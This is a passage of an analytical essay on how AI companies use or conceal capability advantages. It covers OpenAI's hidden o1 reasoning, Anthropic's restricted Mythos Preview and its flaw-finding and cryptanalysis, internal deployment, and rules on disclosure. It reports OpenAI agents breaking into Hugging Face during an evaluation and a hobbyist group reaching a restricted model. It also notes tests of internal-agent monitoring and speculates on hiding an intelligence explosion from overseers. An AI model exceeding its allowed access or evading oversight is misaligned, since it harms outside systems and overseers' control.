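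All these estimates also measure a company's lead from the date its closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for two months before selling it, its real lead would have been two months longer than the estimate.

### What OpenAI gained, and what the hidden reasoning protected

OpenAI grew quickly in the months after it released o1. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to 400 million in February 2025. Annualised revenue rose from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $10 billion in June 2025. The company raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and in March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion at $300 billion. The second round came two months after R1's release, so a free rival did not deter investors.

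Little of this can confidently be credited to o1. Most ChatGPT users did not pay, so they could not use o1-preview when it came out. The model's clearest source of income was a $200-a-month subscription, introduced in December 2024, which included a version of o1 that reasoned for longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a month later that the company was losing money on these subscriptions because people used them so much.

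R1 put pressure on prices. OpenAI charged developers $60 for a million tokens of o1's output, including the reasoning they couldn't see, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's. Eleven days after R1 appeared, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $4.40 per million output tokens. It had announced the model in December, so R1 didn't prompt the release, though it may have influenced the price.

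Selling o1 quickly still looks right under Axelrod and Iliev's model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Google were all working on similar ideas, so the advantage had low persistence and would probably have shrunk within a year even if OpenAI had told nobody. Keeping it secret would have saved some months of lead, but OpenAI would have missed out on the customers and publicity that o1 brought in.

Hiding o1's raw reasoning kept rivals from collecting the best available training material in bulk, so DeepSeek had to produce its own. OpenAI still has not published full details of how it made o1. But the secrecy lost much of its value on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and anyone could download it and generate as much reasoning of similar quality as they could afford.

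OpenAI responded in February by giving users of o3-mini more detailed summaries, but it kept the raw text hidden. Google, which had been showing Gemini's reasoning in full, switched to summaries that May.

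## Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it found

Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic told the public what the model could do but let only chosen organisations use it, whereas OpenAI let anyone pay to use o1 but hid how it reasoned.

### Six weeks inside Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, employees began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a review of its behaviour. Its use became widespread, often with less supervision than employees had given earlier models. Some believed it had made major research contributions by itself, but closer examination did not confirm this.

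The model stayed secret for 30 days, until Fortune (2026) reported on March 26 that a draft blog post about it was in a data store that anyone could search. *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets* (Ng, 2026) attributes the leak to a wrongly configured content management system, the software that runs a website, which had left almost 3,000 unpublished files open. The draft described unprecedented cybersecurity risks, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the model existed and said "early access customers" were already trying it.

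Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither leak involved spies or anything Mythos had done. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, so the website error revealed it only 12 days early, unless the leak hastened the announcement.

### Project Glasswing and the Discord group

Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Quartz reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The independent software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting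 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that restricting access was justified because the industry needed time to prepare.

The restriction failed on the first day. Members of a private Discord channel who gather information about unreleased AI models told Bloomberg that they had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it had learned about from data hackers stole from Mercor, an AI training company.

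The group used the model for two weeks, reportedly not for attacks, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before the US cybersecurity agency CISA did.

These intruders were hobbyists who showed a journalist what they had done. A foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet, so the hobbyists may not have been the only intruders.

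### What the model found

Anthropic said at launch that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gives examples. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected through five million automated tests. Several flaws in the core of the Linux operating system could let an attacker take complete control of a computer.

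By early June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is an average of about 200 per partner in under two months. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

The totals depend on how much code the partners searched as well as on the model's skill. The old flaws are better evidence of a new ability, because human experts and automated tools had years to find them.

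### Reporting a flaw uses it up

Anyone who reports a flaw to the software's maker can no longer exploit it once users install the fix. The report also reveals their ability to find such flaws. A single report could come from a talented person, but reports of thousands of serious flaws within weeks, across every major operating system, would be hard to pass off as human work.

Anthropic keeps the ability to find the next flaw, just as a trading firm that uses up one forecast keeps the method behind it.

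Finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, which examined Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since the ledger can lag behind repairs and partners may fix their own code without telling anyone. Fixing is slower because someone has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else, and many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers.

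Delays are more dangerous when attackers have AI too. Fortune (2026) reports that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders are exposed. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States and four English-speaking partners, warned that the threat was months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gave a similar warning in an open letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

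### Why hoarded flaws lose value

Defenders fix some flaws that an intelligence agency or spyware company was saving. The yearly chance that a secret flaw becomes public, about 5.7% in RAND's older data, is probably much higher now. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Nobody knows how many of these flaws were in secret stockpiles.

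Suppose that in Axelrod and Iliev's die game, AI searches lower a flaw's persistence from 0.94 to 0.5, and stealth is half of persistence in both cases. The flaw's value falls from 6.88 to 4.52, and the best threshold for using it falls from 3 to 2. Agencies would then use their flaws on less important targets, so a large repair effort could provoke more attacks at first, even if it makes computers safer later.

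Attackers can also use AI to replace the flaws they lose, so a stockpile of flaws matters less than access to a model that can keep finding new ones.

### The June export controls

Anthropic (2026) released the successor to Mythos Preview in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1.

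An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

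Anthropic's openness had a drawback here. Officials could act quickly because they knew what its models could do and the models were on the market. If Anthropic had kept them for its own use, there would have been no product to withdraw.

### The attack on HAWK

A large quantum computer could break much of today's cryptography, so the US standards agency NIST is choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. HAWK was a candidate method for making digital signatures, which prove that a message is authentic. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names the mathematician Léo Ducas as one of HAWK's designers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding a serious weakness.

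Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in 60 hours, working with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. Anthropic published the attack on July 28 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the attack exploits a symmetry of the grid that earlier attacks had not used.

The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2^128 steps, so halving its strength to 64 bits reduces the work to about 2^64 steps, or about 18 billion billion times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program can recover a key for HAWK-256, a smaller version of the scheme, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

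Mythos Preview also made an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack works only on a weakened version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, so it doesn't threaten real data.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Because nobody relied on HAWK yet, Anthropic could publish the whole attack, including working code, without endangering anyone. The company got the credit, and NIST avoided adopting a weak standard.

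### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The next discoveries were harder to publish. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

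The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters' sources say Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November, as Faisal reports in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026). OpenAI reportedly paused too. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

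The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a joint statement by three government bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes investors trying to guess what the warnings meant.

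On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates.

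Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Rivals therefore know that the weaknesses exist and who found them, but not how to exploit them. The secret may not last long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. They haven't said whether they found the same ones, but if they did, a third team could probably find them too, and it now has a good reason to look.

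### Publish or withhold

The case for withholding details is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw, because no single update can repair the mathematics. Banks, websites and device makers have to switch to different methods. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying their own switches but still expect them to continue into the first half of 2027. If someone published a practical attack before then, criminals could use it against everyone who had not switched. Spies might also read old messages they had intercepted and stored.

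The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that such weaknesses should be disclosed carefully but opposes slowing the research that finds them. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, and that people trust cryptography because experts have openly tried to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own work.

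Another cryptographer, Matthew Green, thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is just now moving to new algorithms and AI can test them before everyone depends on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is a good argument for publishing attacks like the one on HAWK, but it applies less well to older algorithms that still protect real data.

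Anthropic seems to draw the line in a similar place. On November 30, five days before the joint statement, it published a theoretical attack on some of the lattices used in post-quantum cryptography. Goldwasser says the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems now in use. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also sees no immediate threat but thinks dismissing the result would be a mistake.

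Withholding the details of the other weaknesses harms defenders fairly little, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is affected. But defenders will find it harder to decide which systems to replace first, and outside experts can't check whether officials are overstating or understating the danger.

The NSA may soon control more of this research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the agency is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and limiting what commercial AI users can do. The agency would also see significant findings first under the proposals Faisal describes. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it would have the same conflict of interest it had over EternalBlue. VandeHei says the government has already rejected or pulled back several models without telling the public, which he likens to "a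 secret regulatory regime". He does approve of the government's handling of the encryption problem.

### Who gains from limited release

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. On September 1, almost five months after the project began, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If downloadable models trail by six to seven months in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, anyone could have had a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about November. VulnCheck's count that month suggests defenders had used much of their head start to find flaws and much less to fix them.

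The limited release also helped Anthropic's business. The credits introduced large companies to a model they might later pay for, and the publicity came in the months before Anthropic's stock market launch on November 19. Having fewer users also gave rivals fewer chances to collect the model's answers for distillation. But Anthropic gave up the income it could have earned from selling the model to everyone at once. The decision served both safety and profit, so it is weak evidence about which mattered more to Anthropic.

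Limited release also let Anthropic decide who would be protected first. It started with some of the world's richest technology companies, which could repair their own products while most hospitals, smaller firms and foreign governments waited. This was a reasonable place to start because those companies' products reach billions of people. The June expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations. The partners also compete with one another, which makes it harder for any of them to misuse the model unnoticed. This gives some protection against the danger of exclusive access that Forethought describes.

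Far fewer people know about the cryptographic weaknesses. The Rupture Brief calls this knowledge "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. When a Glasswing partner reports a flaw, the software's maker can confirm and fix it, but nobody outside the group that knows about the cryptographic weaknesses can check whether anyone is exploiting them.

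## AI used only inside the company that built it

A company that uses a model to improve its own software, chips and research doesn't have to show anyone the results, whereas proofs, spyware and propaganda all have to reach someone outside the organisation that made them. Internal use is therefore the strongest apparent exception to the rule that using an advantage reveals it.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves computer programs by a process like natural selection. Engineers supply a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes. One is fast and produces many ideas, and the other is stronger and makes better suggestions. The system runs and scores each new program, stores it in a database, and picks stored programs for the models to work on next. It only works on problems where a computer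 can score the answers.

Google announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025. By then, Google's data centres had spent more than a year using a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which AlphaEvolve had discovered. Google DeepMind says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That code had therefore taken up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that. The larger gain may have been in labour, since work that had taken experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

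These are Google's own figures, but they show why internal use is hard to detect. Google's need for computing grows by much more than 0.7% a year, so nobody could have noticed the saving by watching its buildings or electricity use. Google DeepMind had published a simpler system in 2023, so the general idea was public, but Google chose when to reveal what the new system could do.

Using an AI only internally hardly raises the risk of losing it, so in Axelrod and Iliev's terms its stealth is almost equal to its persistence. Under their formula, the best policy is then to use it at every opportunity. In their die game with a persistence of 0.8, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.8 more than doubles the capability's value, from 5.77 to 12.5. Internal use can also increase the advantage, an effect their model leaves out. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

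Google lost its exclusive use of the method soon after the announcement. *OpenEvolve* (2025) introduced a free version six days later and reported reproducing some of Google's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) mentions other independent projects that followed. Google had explained the design, and anyone with access to a good language model could build something similar. By then, though, Google had already had the savings to itself for a year.

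Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale on July 9, 2026, more than two years after it began using the scheduling rule. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that one logistics company improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% and that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a training system. Google chose these examples as the seller, but they suggest that it had given up some income by keeping the tool to itself.

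### How far internal models lead public ones

Published estimates of the lead are mostly informed guesses, and they measure different things:

- America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, from a think tank aligned with President Trump, puts the lead at about two months in early 2026 but doesn't explain how it got this figure.
- Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, estimate that working inside an AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is Buck's own guess, though it is close to the median view of the company staff he asked. He already hears a lot of industry gossip, so most outsiders are probably further behind.
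- *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that three to nine months usually pass between a new capability first existing and the public hearing about it.

How long a model stays secret or unreleased also varies. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and by Buck and Anders' count, o1 was secret for ten months. People can also know about a capability long before they can use it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) discusses an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it, but *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the public still had no access after four months.

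The lead may have grown since these estimates. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some people wanted to keep future models internal permanently. The sources gave no measurements, but some public evidence supports what they said. The version of Claude that found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research model.

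Months also become a poor measure of the lead if AI speeds up research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If research sped up by the same factor, a two-month lead would equal eight months of progress at the old pace. The real effect is probably smaller, because experiments still take computing time however fast the staff work.

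### Why a company might hide rapid progress

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI soon surpasses people in every important field. The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

A company has less reason to sell its best model if the model is more valuable for the company's own research. It might also fear that rivals would work harder if they knew how far behind they were, that a foreign state would steal the model, or that its own government would shut the project down or take it over.

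AI workers would make secrecy easier to maintain. They can't talk to friends after work, and their employer can record everything they do and erase their memories. A few scientists could direct thousands of them. The company could move junior researchers to other projects instead of dismissing them, to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. It could also use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing, and keep selling weaker models in the meantime.

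Buck and Anders think competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, which keeps the gap between internal and public models small. But a company whose AI had put it well ahead would no longer face that pressure, and outsiders might then learn the least about its models.

### What could give it away

Employees do talk, as Mills's two dozen sources show. In November 2023, ten months before o1-preview came out, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, a forerunner of o1. But the reports gave few details about how it worked. Such leaks tend to reveal that a capability exists before they reveal how it works.

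*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the public could dismiss a leaked claim of dramatically faster research as more AI hype. A reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or logs of the model doing research by itself.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Publishing this suggests that Anthropic did not want to hide rapid progress at the time, but it doesn't show how much a company could hide if it tried.

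**Data centres and electricity.** A data centre looks the same from outside whether a company is using it to serve customers or to do secret research. Suppose the company uses 30% of its computing power for research and 70% for customers. If it switches customers to a model that needs 43% less computing per answer, it can double the research share to 60% without adding a building or using more electricity. An outsider could detect the change only by knowing how many people used the public models and how much computing each answer took. Satellite images are more useful for identifying the few companies that could attempt an intelligence explosion.

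*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives $10 billion to $100 billion as a plausible cost, within a full range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have funded projects of this size, such as a $54 billion gas development in Australia, but they knew what they were buying. The best test so far is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, yet it had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025. That shows investors will fund secret research, though at well below $10 billion.

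An established company can raise money more easily, by selling last year's model while keeping this year's private. It would have to release its best model to customers only if the strongest models needed to learn from millions of real conversations. AlphaEvolve learned from automatic tests instead, but many tasks can't be scored that way.

**Spies.** The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. AI companies have been easier to penetrate. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A foreign intelligence service could probably do at least as well as the hacker. But spies report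 to their own governments, so China might learn about a secret project that American voters and legislators don't know about.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and the break-in made the evaluation public. An internal model can therefore be exposed when it reaches outside systems, even if its developer hasn't decided to use it on anyone.

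Together, these signs make it unlikely that a large company could now hide rapid progress. Outsiders are much less likely to learn from them how fast the company is progressing, with what model, or by what method.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, also covers some internal use. The US voluntary framework comes from the executive order of June 2026.

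| Rule | Status | What it requires | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use every quarter; incident reports within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | Key terms such as "extensively" undefined; no register of developers; no independent checks |
| RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | The same undefined terms; no whistleblower protection; no independent checks |
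| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | A detailed report when a model goes on the market, including how the company has used it; reports of serious incidents at any stage | Mostly high-level documents for models that stay internal; companies judge which changes need a new assessment |
| US framework | Ordered June 2026; voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners | Aimed at models meant for release; unclear whether it gives access during development |

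All four depend heavily on what companies choose to tell the government. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. A quarterly summary can also arrive too late, since Mythos Preview's secret period would fit into half a quarter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model, which would reduce that delay.

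Governments can restrict internal use once they know about a model. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models applied to its foreign employees as well as its customers. But the order reportedly named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no such controls.

Rules that apply at release may make secrecy more attractive. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a powerful new model, and *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such requirements could delay release without slowing internal use. The public would then fall further behind while the company kept using the model to build the next one.

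### Reporting, access and compulsory sale

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, who has access and what safeguards apply. The disclosures would include details that help outsiders detect rapid progress, such as the share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models, how long those models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

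Disclosure could help rivals copy a company's methods or provoke them into moving faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This is a sensible compromise, but a company determined to hide its progress could falsify its reports, so someone has to check them. Outside checks can work, as when a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

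Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports regular public risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests offering companies benefits, such as access to energy or help with security, in return for openness.

The America First Policy Institute would go further and give agencies such as the NSA access to a model as soon as it matches or beats its developer's best existing model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Agencies could then prepare defences before a rival built or stole something similar. But government access would not necessarily inform the public. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that a company could protect itself from whistleblowers by bringing the president into the secret, because the president would then see them as traitors. This would enlarge the group with exclusive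 access without giving outsiders a way to check it.

That essay's preferred approach is more open. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model still in internal use. Spies could more easily get in among so many users, but according to the essay, China would probably learn about the models anyway.

The most drastic proposal, from the blog Planned Obsolescence, is to require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. Customers would then have the same tools as the developer. Hackers, rivals and journalists would quickly discover what the model could do.

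Compulsory sale would also give those tools to criminals, and let rivals use the model for their own research or copy it by distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours releasing models early but concedes that the biggest drawback of doing so is plausibly that it speeds up everyone's AI research. A company could also evade the rule by charging a price nobody would pay, or by selling a version without the model's most valuable abilities. If regulators prevented both, a company could not use any model too dangerous to sell. Project Glasswing would then have been illegal, because it gave defenders a model that attackers could not buy.

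A waiting period would slow internal use without putting a dangerous model on the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Regulators would still need some way to know when a company had started using the model.

### How much outward action a larger lead would need

Using AI only internally delays exposure and can increase the company's advantage in the meantime, but the company still has to sell, trade, persuade or build something to gain power over outsiders. With a much larger lead, it might need to take fewer of these actions. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that when AI is rapidly improving AI, a company a few months ahead could end up with systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. If research ran ten times faster than it does today, a three-month lead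 would equal two and a half years of progress at the current pace. The blog suggests that such a company might design weapons that threatened the US military, although somebody would still have to build them.

A larger lead makes secrecy easier only if the number of outward actions a company needs falls faster than the risk of each one rises. If a company needs 1,000 such actions to reach a goal, and each has a 1% chance of revealing its advantage, exposure is almost certain. With a better model that needs only ten actions, the company would have a 90% chance of keeping its secret. But bigger successes attract more attention. If each of the ten actions had a 10% chance of revealing the advantage, the chance of keeping the secret would fall to 35%.

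A company could lower that risk by making its actions look like ordinary business. Buck and Anders expect developers to sell more finished products, such as research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests a company could enter fields such as finance, where a little extra intelligence earns a lot of money. Rivals might not ask why the company kept succeeding until it was already very rich.
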